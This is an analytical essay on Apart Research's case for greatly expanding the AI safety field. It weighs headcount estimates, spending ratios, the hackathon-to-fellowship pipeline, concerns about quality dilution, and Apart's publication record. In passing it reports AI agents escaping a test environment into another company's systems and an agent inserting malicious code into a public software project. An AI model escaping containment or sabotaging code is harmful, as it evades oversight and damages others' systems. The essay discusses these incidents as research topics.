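# Apart Research's argument that the AI safety field must grow by orders of magnitude

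## Apart Research and the size of the AI safety field

Apart Research is a nonprofit organisation that Esben Kran and colleagues founded in 2022. It runs weekend research hackathons in AI safety, open to anyone, and longer programmes for people who do well in them. Apart runs these events because it argues that the AI safety field is far too small for its task and should grow by orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so growth by three orders would turn a thousand workers into a million.

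The AI safety field consists of the people and organisations working mainly to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Some do technical work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, studying how models produce their outputs, or looking for training methods that make models behave as their developers intend. Others work on policy by advising governments, drafting standards and campaigning for rules.

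The harms range from criminals using AI to attack computer systems to humans losing control of AI, and some researchers think human extinction is possible. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the risk of extinction. *AISN #81*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, and that the heads of leading AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

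Anyone who takes such outcomes seriously has a reason to ask how many people are trying to prevent them. A small field leaves some problems that nobody is working on, while AI companies keep hiring people to make their models more capable. But headcount only measures effort, and nobody knows how many researchers the problem needs or whether more researchers would solve it faster.

### What Apart does

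In a November 2025 appeal to donors, Apart Research described three programmes that lead into one another. A sprint is a weekend hackathon in which teams carry out a small research project in about 48 hours and submit a short report. The Studio gives the teams behind promising sprint projects four to six weeks to develop a research proposal. The Fellowship, formerly Apart Lab, is a part-time programme of four to six months that aims at a publishable paper. At each step, Apart decides who continues based on their work so far.

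The next sprint, Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), will run online from 11 to 13 December. It concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. When an agent is involved in an incident, such as slipping malicious code into a public software project, investigators have no reliable way to tell whether a person is steering it. Participants can collect traces of real agents, simulate agents with a known degree of human steering, or build a method for distinguishing autonomous agents from human-directed ones. The organisers suggest, for example, looking at timing, since an autonomous agent may act on a fixed schedule, while a human-directed one acts after a delay typical of a person. Entry is free. The sign-up form requires a name, an email address and a location, and "No prior experience" is one of the answers to an optional question about AI safety.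 Teams compete for $8,000 in cash, and some will go on to the Fellowship.

Kran led Apart in its early years. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of the debate about AI safety careers takes place, Kran used the title of co-director and published a post called "AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it". By November 2025 Apart was calling Kran its previous CEO. Jaime Raldúa Veuthey, who has a background in robotics research and software engineering, now runs the organisation. In October 2026, Apart Research's *About* page still listed Kran as a board member and listed Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier as research advisor.

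The sprints started small. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, recommended two early grants totalling $130,050 for four hackathons. By November 2025 Apart had run 45, with more than 5,000 participants and 485 submitted reports. Eleven months later it reported totals of more than 50 sprints, 8,700 participants and 1,700 projects.

These two sets of totals imply a somewhat odd jump in reports per participant. Up to November 2025, Apart received about one report for every ten participants, but the participants added since then would have to have submitted about one for every three. Perhaps far more teams now finish their projects, or perhaps Apart changed what it counts as a project. Neither total measures how many people Apart has added to the field, since a participant may have spent only one weekend on AI safety.

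Apart has also changed how it presents itself. In its 2025 appeal, it emphasized field-building, which means bringing people and resources into a research field rather than doing the research, and said it focused on turning technical talent into published AI safety researchers. In late 2026, Apart puts research first. It develops research and evaluations on harmful manipulation by advanced AI, and also helps people enter the field through sprints and fellowships. A Research Division defines the risks, builds tests for them, runs the tests on advanced models and publishes the findings for use in oversight.

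The staff list fits the new description. Of the eight people listed, two are research scientists, two are evaluations engineers, one coordinates the sprints and one leads the Fellowship. Apart was also interested in manipulation before it adopted the new wording. Its best-known paper introduced DarkBench, a test for "dark patterns" in language models, or design tricks that steer users against their own interests. The paper was selected for an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and led the EU's AI Office to invite Kran to advise on manipulation tests.

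Apart's mission is now wider than running a talent pipeline. The pipeline has also changed. As of December 2026, the programme menu on Apart's website lists sprints, fellowships and a new "Grand Challenges" programme on hard open problems, but does not list the Studio by name. Judging Apart only by the number of people it brings into the field would miss a good part of its work, and a donor who wants to fund only field-building should check which part the money supports.

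### How many people work on AI safety

The most useful figures come from Stephen McAleese, who has counted the field twice in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount shared among part-timers. The 2022 count came to about 400 FTEs, 300 of them technical. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, September 2025) puts the total at about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, which covers governance, policy research and advocacy.

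McAleese listed every AI safety organisation that turned up in a search, with its founding year and an estimate of its safety staff. For each estimate, McAleese looked at the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and its published work, then made "an intuitive guess". The technical list has 70 organisations, and the 67 still active in 2025 had 604 FTEs. The largest are the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50, and Anthropic, with 40. Many have five or fewer. The non-technical list has 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, and the largest is the European AI Office, with 50.

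McAleese then fitted curves to the totals for 2010 to 2025. An exponential curve fitted the technical field best, with the number of organisations growing by 24% a year and FTEs by 21%. At 21% a year, the technical field doubles in a little under four years and grows tenfold in about twelve. Growing tenfold within a few years, let alone a thousandfold, would require a sharp break with the trend.

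McAleese reported that the non-technical side of the field grew by roughly 30% a year, but also found that a straight line fitted the data well. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth falls over time and the 30% can only be a kind of average.

Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years is about 40% a year, much faster than the fitted curves, and part of that gap probably comes from better counting. Organisations founded in 2023 or later account for only about 200 of the non-technical FTEs in McAleese's table. The other 300 or so work at organisations that already existed in 2022, when McAleese counted 100 non-technical FTEs in total. Some of those organisations have surely grown since, but McAleese also says that the new lists include more organisations than the old ones did, and any organisation missed in 2022 but found in 2025 adds to the apparent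 growth.

A second error has the opposite effect. The 2025 model assumes that each organisation has had its current number of staff every year since its founding, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This inflates the totals for the early years and makes the fitted growth look slower than it was. One commenter remembered at most 30 people working on catastrophic risks from AI in 2015, while the model's figure is about 50. McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high.

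The entry for Apart shows how rough the individual guesses are. McAleese at first listed Apart twice, with 10 and with 40 FTEs. When a reader asked whether this was intentional, McAleese called it a mistake and promised to delete one row. The table now lists Apart with 30. Two months after the estimate came out, Apart told donors that it had about four full-time staff. Research fellows could explain part of the difference, depending on whether McAleese meant to include them.

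Most readers who objected to the totals thought they were too low. The most serious objection came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, who pointed out that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which left out professors who work on the same problems without using the label. The researcher added that the center had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 McAleese had listed. McAleese accepted the main point and had suspected something similar in an earlier forum thread, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, guessing that academic work on safety had grown faster than the new organisations had.

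Another commenter noticed that McAleese always revises the estimates upward. The 2022 post listed fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, and the 2025 post lists more than 100 for the same year. The commenter reasoned that if each new count includes people whom earlier counts missed, the present figure may be 50 to 100% too low, which would put the technical field at 900 to 1,200 FTEs. McAleese replied that some of the upward revision came from the changed assumption about staff in earlier years, so this correction is probably too large.

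Some counts are also too high. McAleese listed Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25 FTEs, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks from the most advanced AI. Undercounting still seems to be the bigger problem, since the lists can miss whole university departments, while overcounting affects a few broad institutes.

One reader also doubted that the growth was exponential, because the most recent points seemed to level off into an S-curve. McAleese replied that the data stopped in September 2025 and so left out organisations that would start later in the year. That is a fair explanation for a small dip in the last point, but telling the two curves apart will take several more years of counts, because they look almost identical in their early stages.

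No comparable count of the whole field seems to exist for 2026. If McAleese's growth rates had held, the total would have reached roughly 1,400 FTEs by September 2026, but this extrapolates from shaky numbers. For the AI companies alone, a March 2026 Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A summary of the column on the website Mentat, *Safety's rounding error*, gives a count of about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

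McAleese's lists include only about 105 FTEs at the first three of those companies, and none at xAI. Hiring since September 2025 might explain some of the difference, but definitions probably explain more. McAleese tried to include only teams that work full-time on safety, whereas Mentat notes that Olson's tally leaves open what counts as a safety role. The tally could therefore include both people who remove abusive content from a chatbot and people who study whether a model deceives its developers.

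Even if the estimate were doubled, the AI safety field would be small compared with the AI industry. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported in June 2026 that American employers had posted about 1.6 million AI development jobs since 2010. Postings are not a count of workers, and sixteen years of them cannot be compared directly with one year's headcount, but the gap is still enormous. It may also be widening, since one of McAleese's commenters estimated that the workforce making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40% a year, faster than McAleese's figure of 21% for technical safety.

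Whether a field of this size is too small depends on the comparison. One commenter compared it with the 690,900 full-time equivalents in green jobs in the United Kingdom in 2023, and another objected that those are not research jobs. McAleese preferred to look at large scientific projects. The Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine had about 2,000, with some 3,000 more people in manufacturing and logistics. These figures are rough, because McAleese got them from ChatGPT with web search. McAleese concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. Reaching that size would mean growing the field by a factor of perhaps three to five, well short of one order of magnitude. A reader replied that a few thousand might be enough, but that having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having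 too many.

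## The case for rapid growth through open hackathons

In its funding appeals from 2023 to 2025, Apart set no target for the size of the AI safety field. "Orders of magnitude" summarises its position and is not a quotation. The appeals do contain an argument for growing the field through open hackathons, and it comes down to five premises:

1. The world puts very little effort into AI safety compared with AI development.
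2. Many capable people around the world could help, but nobody is using them.
3. Employers who want credentials, and programmes that require people to move or leave their jobs, keep many of them out.
4. Open events that judge people by what they produce can find them.
5. Large numbers of small projects also explore questions that other researchers neglect.

Apart Research's argument has changed little since 2023. In its application that year, *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, Apart asked donors to pay for the role, citing "a shortage of researchers" and presenting hackathons as a way to find talent across the world. In 2025 it wrote of "untapped technical talent", by which it mostly means people who already have a career in science or engineering. That year it also objected to the label "undergraduate talent pipeline". Apart estimated that mid-career technical people made up about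 30 to 40% of its sprint participants, but offered to double-check the number.

Such people have a lot to lose by entering the field in the usual ways. A physicist with a mortgage is unlikely to move to London or San Francisco for a three-month fellowship that may lead nowhere, but could give up a weekend. Marius Hobbhahn, who had just founded the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, made a similar point without referring to Apart. He wrote in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that hardly anyone with a family or an established job would risk becoming an independent researcher. Both claims are impressions from people who were hiring at the time, and neither Hobbhahn nor Apart measured how many people these barriers keep out.

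Hobbhahn guessed that for every place in the field, there were 2 to 20 people who could fill it. The low figure counts those who could contribute within a month of starting, and the high figure includes those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. This supports Apart's claim that talent is going to waste, but it fits poorly with the claim that the field needs hackathons to find that talent. Hobbhahn was mostly thinking of people who had already applied to AI safety organisations and training programmes and been turned away, and who need jobs more than hackathons.

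The premise about small projects covers two different uses of volume: completing work that someone has already defined, and exploring neglected questions. In March 2024 Apart ran a sprint of the first kind with METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR knew what it wanted and needed many people to produce it. Apart Research reported later that year that the 168 participants came up with 230 ideas for new tests, wrote detailed specifications for 108 and implemented 28. Exploring neglected questions is harder, because participants have to think of something that specialists have missed. Apart calls this "horizon-scanning", and in 2025 it gave its latest work on dark patterns and on the science of testing models as examples of neglected topics. It also listed "diminishing returns on novelty" among the ways its hackathons could fail, since later sprints may mostly produce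 ideas that someone had at an earlier one.

### The spending gap

Apart's most direct statement about scale is a February 2024 blog post, *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*. In it, Kran compared more than $67 billion of yearly investment in AI development with $250 million for AI safety, a ratio of about 270 to 1.

Despite the title, Kran argues in the post for starting companies rather than running hackathons. He says donors will never match what investors spend on AI, but businesses and governments will pay for products that make AI reliable, so safety work should serve that market. He describes products for securing deployed models, monitoring them, aligning them with what users intend, and defending society against attacks that use AI. He also warns founders about scaling too fast, since a high-growth culture can pull a company away from its original purpose.

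*Can startups be impactful in AI safety?*, a follow-up by Kran and Vaidheeswaran (2024), looked at the growing number of technical AI safety startups. Kran then put the idea into practice by co-founding Seldon Labs, a for-profit accelerator for AI security companies. The companies in its first batch later raised more than $10 million in total. Startups and hackathons can help each other. Kran says that Seldon supported its companies' hiring through Apart's network, including with a hackathon for 1,000 people. But someone could accept the argument about the spending gap and still think the money should go to startups rather than hackathons.

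The gap is also less clear than it looks. A commenter asked whether the $67 billion already included a lot of work on reliability, security, monitoring and oversight, which was most of the AI work the commenter saw at an ordinary job. Kran replied, "You are completely right", and said the main point was that the AI safety field makes too little use of commercial markets.

This concession matters because the headline ratio of 270 to 1 depends largely on what counts as safety. If a tenth of the $67 billion went to work of that kind, safety spending would be about $7 billion against $60 billion for everything else, a ratio of roughly 9 to 1. Even if the share were only 1%, the ratio would fall to about 70 to 1.

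Kran could have defended the narrower claim that the gap stays large if AI safety includes only work meant to prevent a catastrophe. That definition would exclude security work such as a company stopping its chatbot from leaking customer data. The gap is also large when measured by headcount. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum post with no connection to Apart, gives a plausible figure of 100,000 researchers working on AI capabilities, compared with 300 working on alignment.

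Both ratios show that few people work on the problem, which is a good reason to expect that one more person would make a difference. But they don't establish how big the field should be, because that depends on how much work the problem takes.

### Three orders of magnitude

Hobbhahn estimated how much the field would have to grow, in a section he warned was fairly speculative. He assumed that solving alignment is about as hard as the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people, or the Apollo programme, which employed 400,000. He also assumed that 100 to 500 people were working on alignment full-time in 2023. The field would then have to grow by a factor of between 260 and 4,000, depending on which figures are compared, so "about three orders of magnitude" is a fair summary.

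At the time, the median estimate of Ajeya Cotra, who is known for forecasting AI progress, was that AI would transform the world around 2040. This left about 15 years for the field to grow by three orders of magnitude, or tenfold every five years. Hobbhahn expected such AI by 2033 or earlier and preferred tenfold growth every two years.

To grow tenfold in five years, a field has to grow by about 58% a year (1.585⁵ ≈ 10). The table compares this rate with the growth rates from the previous section, which come from McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

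| Growth per year | What it corresponds to | Years to grow tenfold | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | Technical staff, fitted trend for 2010–2025 | 12.1 | 36 |
| 24% | Technical organisations, same period | 10.7 | 32 |
| 40% | All staff, from the 2022 and 2025 counts | 6.8 | 21 |
| 58% | Tenfold in five years | 5 | 15 |
| 216% | Tenfold in two years (Hobbhahn's preference) | 2 | 6 |

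Even the 40% row probably overstates growth, because part of that increase came from better counting. The field has already fallen far behind the path Hobbhahn wanted. Tenfold growth from 2023 to 2025 would have produced 1,000 to 5,000 people working on alignment, while McAleese counted about 600 technical FTEs.

The growth required has also changed a little. Starting from McAleese's total of 1,100 people, the field would have to grow by a factor of about 120 to match the size of the Manhattan Project and about 360 to match Apollo. A literal thousandfold increase would now give 1.1 million people, well above either.

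I think the comparison itself is the bigger problem. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, employed a few thousand people. Most of Apollo's 400,000 worked for contractors that manufactured rockets, spacecraft and ground equipment. Hobbhahn did not separate the researchers from everyone else. If you count only people doing something like research, the target drops to thousands or perhaps tens of thousands. The lower end is close to the few thousand people McAleese had in mind.

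Both projects also had a fairly well-defined goal, so managers could split the work into parts and hire for each, but researchers disagree about what a solution to alignment would look like. If the hard part is finding the right idea, a hundred times as many people would give the field more chances to find it, but they might not find it a hundred times faster.

One version of the problem would need hundreds of thousands of people. In *AGI Security*, a Future of Life Institute podcast (2025), Kran argued that society has to rebuild its infrastructure, from data centres to the protocols AI agents use to communicate, to be secure against advanced AI. That is industrial work on the scale of the Apollo programme. But most of the people doing it would be engineers at ordinary companies and public agencies, and it isn't obvious that a weekend research hackathon is the way to recruit them.

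In the same interview, Kran said that investment in data centres is "an order of magnitude or more" larger than Apollo, giving the $500 billion Stargate project as an example. This compares spending, so it doesn't show how many safety researchers the world needs. It also isn't adjusted for inflation. Apollo cost about $26 billion at the time, or more than $250 billion in today's money, so Stargate is closer to twice its size.

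Hobbhahn proposed yet another remedy, creating more organisations that could give people full-time jobs. A handful of existing organisations could perhaps manage tenfold growth every four years, but not every two. Both Kran's post and Hobbhahn's give reasons to want a much larger field, but neither gives a reason to prefer hackathons. Apart's case for hackathons therefore has to rely on its claims about how well it finds people.

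### How Apart selects people

A sprint is a test of ability that anyone can take. Participants run a pilot experiment during the weekend, whereas people arrive at an academic workshop with finished work. Established researchers in the field then review the reports, and Apart uses their reviews to decide which teams to invite to continue. Apart describes this as selection on merit, "disregarding CVs".

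In late 2024, Apart added the Studio, where teams write research proposals. Before then, promising teams went straight from a weekend hackathon into a fellowship lasting months, and Apart wanted a more efficient pipeline. A proposal takes far less work than a fellowship and lets Apart check whether a team has a good research question.

The Fellowship takes the best proposals. Fellows work remotely as lead authors of their own paper. According to Apart's 2024 description, each project goes through four stages, with weekly meetings and a review of the team's work at every stage. Apart also provides computing power, project management and contact with outside advisers.

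Most participants leave the programme early, as Apart Research intends. Its November 2025 appeal described the programme as "a funnel with a wide entry and a narrow exit", and said Apart would rather concentrate resources on the most promising people than push everyone through. Those who leave early still have some research experience and a report to show.

Open hackathons make sense if you can't tell in advance who will be good at research. Hobbhahn used the same reasoning in reply to people who thought a few exceptional researchers would do nearly all the valuable work. Even if they are right, nobody knows who those researchers will be, so it is better to bet on many people. A weekend is a small commitment for both participants and organizers, whereas a fellowship takes months of scarce attention.

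Judging work instead of CVs doesn't remove the advantages of a good background. Someone who has spent ten years writing software will usually produce a better report in 48 hours than someone who learned to program last year. But the software engineer no longer needs a degree from the right university or a contact in the field. The format is also biased towards teams that can "iterate fast", which Apart counts as a benefit. A slow and careful theorist might do badly at a sprint even if the field needs that person's work.

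The small size of Apart's fellowship is in some tension with the aim of rapid growth. Tenfold growth from 1,100 FTEs means adding about 10,000, and the fellowship had taken in 105 people in total by November 2025. For sprints to substantially increase the size of the field, many of the people who leave after a weekend would have to enter AI safety by another route.

### What a local hub adds

Local groups can join a sprint without designing one, which makes it easier to bring more people into the field. Renan Araujo ran a hackathon on AI governance with Apart in April 2023, for about 30 people connected to Condor Camp, a talent programme for Brazilian university students. Araujo had considered organising one independently, but writing good questions and finding speakers and mentors would have been too much work. Apart provided all three. Apart also judges projects centrally, so experts review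 the best ones from all locations together instead of holding a separate review in each city.

The hackathons had grown considerably by 2026. One sprint that year had 17 physical hubs across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, and received 216 reports. Local organisers need little experience. For example, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon set up the Bogotá hub in six weeks, mostly alone, and rented a large house for the weekend.

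The hackathon drew 179 applicants and 33 participants. They had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages, with a national election on the Sunday. Twenty-five of them, working in 11 teams, submitted one. Most had never done AI safety research before. Of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand, two had published work on AI safety, and nine had at most taken a course or read about the field. Afterwards, 16 answered Apart's survey and nine answered a shorter one about the hub, so feedback on the weekend covers about half of the participants at best.

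This is decent evidence for one part of Apart's argument. Some people in Bogotá will work through an election weekend on AI safety if someone gives them a place to do it, and most of them were new to the field. The judges gave the hub four of the 13 awards and honourable mentions. But Bogotá did better than any other hub in the sprint, and most hubs received no award, so it is a poor guide to what a typical hub achieves.

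The hub's 33 participants produced eleven reports, or one for every three people. Apart's figures imply the same rate for participants added since November 2025, far above the earlier rate of one for every ten. One possible explanation, which is a guess based on this hub alone, is that people who have travelled to a house full of other teams are more likely to finish than people who signed up online.

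When the organiser wrote up the results, Apart had not yet chosen which teams would continue. Participants wanted to keep working, and the organiser, who was unpaid and had a full-time job, had arranged a reunion, individual calls and a group for sharing opportunities. By then, the main limit on what the group could do next was how many evenings the organiser had free.

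## Whether volume lowers research quality and dilutes the field

An open hackathon lets in people who may know nothing about AI safety, gives them a weekend, and rewards the ones who finish something. Critics of fast growth worry that newcomers may write bad papers that waste everyone's time, or decent papers about questions that don't matter much. These critics use the word "dilution" for both problems, meaning that the field's average quality falls or that its attention drifts away from its hardest problems. Nearly all of them are writing about the whole field or other training programmes, and none of the critics below is writing about Apart.

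### Easy problems and hard ones

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) accused most of the field of "streetlighting" in *The Field of AI Alignment*. The term comes from an old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth thinks most of his colleagues choose problems they can make progress on, whether or not solving them would help humanity survive.

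This could happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest, as two hypothetical graduates illustrate. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report the information it has even when the people checking it can be fooled. She correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves to governance work. Bob spends the same few months on debate, in which models produce opposing arguments so that a human can judge which is right. He gets some toy results, feels that he is making progress and keeps his funding. If this happens a few hundred times, most of the field will be working on whatever produces results quickly.

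A sprint would run the same selection in 48 hours. Alice would have little to submit on Sunday night, and a judge would struggle to tell her apart from someone who hadn't tried.

Wentworth doesn't argue for his premise that most researchers are streetlighting. He says answering every researcher's defence would take hundreds of pages, and links to other posts instead. He also accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones, since his model has researchers crowding onto them either way. The Alice and Bob example is therefore a good reason to distrust a topic's popularity as a sign of its importance, but it can't show that popular topics are useless. One later reviewer of the post thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers sensibly prioritising tractable problems.

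Jobs may push researchers the same way. In May 2026, in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Braun wished that the field's median researcher would take on far more ambitious problems. Braun thought employers and funders discourage ambition, partly because ambitious proposals rarely have good short-term milestones. Braun guessed that one researcher with an unusual agenda could earn at least ten times as much by joining an AI company and doing less ambitious safety work.

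The claim about funders is less well supported. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) replied that they could quickly think of about $40 million in ambitious grants the organization had made over the previous year. All of these grants funded mathematical work aimed at stronger safety guarantees.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety organisation Redwood Research and sits on Apart's board, disagreed with Braun more deeply. He thought LessWrong's users were already "too enthusiastic and credulous about novel ambitious research directions". His main example was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations happen inside a model. He wrote that it "was probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall" because the people who worked on it could have done something else. He also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse.

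Wentworth and Shlegeris both think the field has wasted a lot of talent, but they would send it in nearly opposite directions, which makes it hard to say what an undiluted field would look like. Shlegeris's example is the more awkward one for Apart, since most of its earliest papers were about mechanistic interpretability. Apart Research attributed this to a former research director's interests. If that is right, the crowding came from the director's choice of topics rather than from newcomers drifting towards easy work. Sprint organisers also set the theme, so they could steer participants towards harder or less popular questions.

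Someone replying to Braun pointed out that the median researcher is probably new to AI safety, and perhaps to research, and so should not be much more ambitious. Braun agreed that narrow projects are valuable, especially for new researchers, and called the original sentence about the median "very much a finger to the wind". On this view, a small weekend project is a good way to start, but it is a problem if the same person is still doing small weekend projects three years later.

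### Attention and norms

Good papers also have to compete with other papers for readers. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied what happens to a field's ideas when researchers publish many more papers in it. They used 1.8 billion citations among about 90 million papers, published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 fields, to compare years when a field produced few papers with years when it produced many.

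They expected growth to slow the turnover of ideas, for two reasons. Readers with too much to read rely on work they already know, so authors tie their papers to famous ones and avoid ideas that don't fit with them. And when new ideas arrive too quickly, they crowd each other out before any can spread.

Citation data fit this theory. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, while the share of the least-cited half fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. The ranking of the 50 most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in large fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 at 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 at 100,000, where 1 would mean an identical order.

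Chu and Evans also looked at how disruptive new papers were. Roughly, a paper is disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the older work it builds on. The last column in the table is the first column multiplied by the third.

| Papers published per year | Share that are disruptive | Share among the most disruptive 5% of all papers | Highly disruptive papers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
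| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The number of highly disruptive papers rises as a field grows, even though their share falls. A hundred times as many papers gives about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, so the returns to volume shrink quickly but stay positive. To argue that growth does harm, a critic also has to show that good papers get lost. There is some evidence for that, since a new paper's chance of ever joining the most-cited 0.1% falls as its field gets larger.

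Part of the effect comes from age, because old fields tend to be large. Chu and Evans tried to separate the two in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* by controlling for the year and for differences between fields. With these controls, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between yearly rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The raw figures imply an increase of almost 0.25, so the controls remove more than half of the apparent effect of size. The two researchers say they can't rule out other causes. A stable list of famous papers also doesn't have to mean stagnation. The same 1976 paper has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, even though the field has kept advancing.

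With about 1,100 full-time equivalents, AI safety probably publishes a number of papers closer to the top row of the table than to the bottom one. Tenfold growth might move it down a row. But its researchers also read and publish in machine learning, which is already enormous, so they would face a large volume of papers even if AI safety stayed small.

Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Its organisers, who know the subject well, often read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed. They rejected 59 papers before review for incomprehensible abstracts or blatantly made-up references, but reviewers still complained about wasting time on low-effort papers written by AI.

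This is good evidence that weak papers use up attention, but AI tools may contribute to the problem as much as new people do. One person was first author on six of the 2026 submissions. The best work still got through, and a detector found little AI writing in more than 90% of the workshop's spotlight papers. The reviews are more worrying, because the detector flagged all of the text in 17% of them as AI-written. When a heavily AI-written paper had one human review and one AI review, the AI review's score was 1.38 points higher on average.

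Hackathon participants have the same tools, which might help explain why Apart now receives many more reports per participant than it used to. Apart could test this by running a detector over several years of sprint reports.

Fast growth also changes who teaches whom. If nobody left, a field growing by 21% a year would have about 32% of its people in their first two years. At 58% a year, the rate needed for tenfold growth in five years, the share would be 60%. At the tenfold growth every two years that Hobbhahn preferred, it would be 90%, and most people would be learning what counts as good evidence from someone who had arrived a few months before them. Standards wouldn't necessarily fall, since experienced scientists would bring their own, but researchers in such a field would have to write down a lot of what they now pass on in conversation.

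### Apart's publication record

By November 2025, Apart Research had received 485 sprint reports and counted 22 peer-reviewed papers, or about one paper for every 22 reports. Few weekend projects deserve to become papers, so the fellowship is a fairer comparison. Fellows work in teams of about three, so 105 fellows would make about 35 projects, and 22 papers would mean that about 60% of those projects led to one. The real rate is lower if some of the papers came from staff or if one project produced two.

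Peer-reviewed papers also face very different standards. A main-conference paper at NeurIPS or ICLR, two of the leading machine learning conferences, competes with thousands of other submissions. Workshops at the same conferences are usually easier to get into and often accept unfinished work. In late 2024, Apart Research described its 13 peer-reviewed papers as six main-conference papers and nine workshop acceptances. These add up to 15, presumably because some papers appeared at more than one venue.

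Apart gave no such breakdown for the 22. DarkBench, its test for manipulative design in chatbots, was a main-conference paper at ICLR 2025, and another paper was accepted to the main conference at NeurIPS later that year. If the 22 include both, at least eight are main-conference papers. Apart teams also had four workshop papers at that NeurIPS, including one spotlight.

Apart described DarkBench's oral presentation as an award for the top 1.8% of accepted papers, but the 1.8% is probably a share of all submissions. Either way, it's an excellent result for a small organisation, though one outstanding paper is weak evidence of the quality of the other 21.

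In October 2026, Apart Research advertised "60+" publications in AI safety. Its text on the event page for a January 2026 hackathon gave 22 peer-reviewed papers. The newer figure is probably broader, since otherwise Apart's total would have nearly tripled in about nine months. Apart didn't label the 60+ publications as peer-reviewed, so they could include preprints, technical reports or papers that former fellows wrote elsewhere. Until Apart explains the newer figure, 22 is the safer number to use for peer-reviewed work.

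None of this would persuade Wentworth, who sees papers as the kind of visible output that kept Bob going. Citations are weak evidence too. The organisations that Apart Research listed in 2025 as having cited its work include Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but also the games company Ubisoft and the Space Telescope Science Institute. A better test is whether anyone responsible for an AI system has used the research.

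*Rethinking CyberSecEval* does fairly well by that standard, although it was only a workshop paper. It criticised the tests that Meta used to measure the cybersecurity risks of its Llama models, and the researchers raised these criticisms directly with Meta's internal team at a conference. The work also helped Apart's staff get invited to speak at the EU AI Office's first workshop on evaluations. None of this establishes whether Meta changed its tests as a result.

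The paper grew out of the sprint that Apart held with METR in March 2024, which is the best example of Apart turning volume into something useful. Of the participants' 230 ideas, a little under half reached the specification stage and 28 became working tests.

Ten of the people who had built tests then became Apart fellows and started five research projects. Six months later, Apart Research reported that NeurIPS workshops had accepted papers from two of the projects and that the other three were still under way. The accepted papers were *Rethinking CyberSecEval* and *CryptoFormalEval*, which is about finding flaws in cryptographic protocols. Six of the fellows were moving into AI safety from careers in tech and cybersecurity, and four were still students.

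It probably helped a lot that METR had defined the work. A beginner can build a test to someone else's specification and find out within a weekend whether it runs, but it is much harder to judge a new idea about alignment in that time. Apart's account does not include how many of the 28 tests METR went on to use, which would be the most direct measure of their quality.

### Judging 234 reports

Admitting many people to the field does less damage if those who select among them at the next stage choose well. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes that selection in unusual detail. Tim Schipper was a judge at Apart's AI Incident Response Sprint in September 2026, which drew 971 sign-ups and 234 entries. Its theme came from an incident that July, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and spent days inside the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Schipper was given eight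 reports to judge, with an estimate that each would take 20 to 30 minutes, including written feedback.

Reading every entry once at that speed would take 78 to 117 hours, the work of about 30 judges reading eight reports each. That is a lot of expert time for one weekend event, and each entry would still get only a quick read.

Judges score each report from one to five on potential impact, execution and presentation. A three means "solid hackathon work", and Apart expects no more than 5 to 10% of projects to earn a five on any score. Schipper thought the public rubric and written feedback were better than those in most review processes. The eight reports averaged 2.75 for impact, 2.38 for execution and 2.88 for presentation, so a typical report fell a little short of solid. Two of them "stood up properly", which Schipper considered normal for a weekend.

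Schipper expected to become stricter or more lenient while scoring the reports, and wrote a short script to check. The first four reports averaged 2.50 on presentation, and the last four averaged 3.25. Schipper concluded that the scoring standard had dropped by three quarters of a level over that time. The gaps for impact and execution were smaller, at 0.50 and 0.25.

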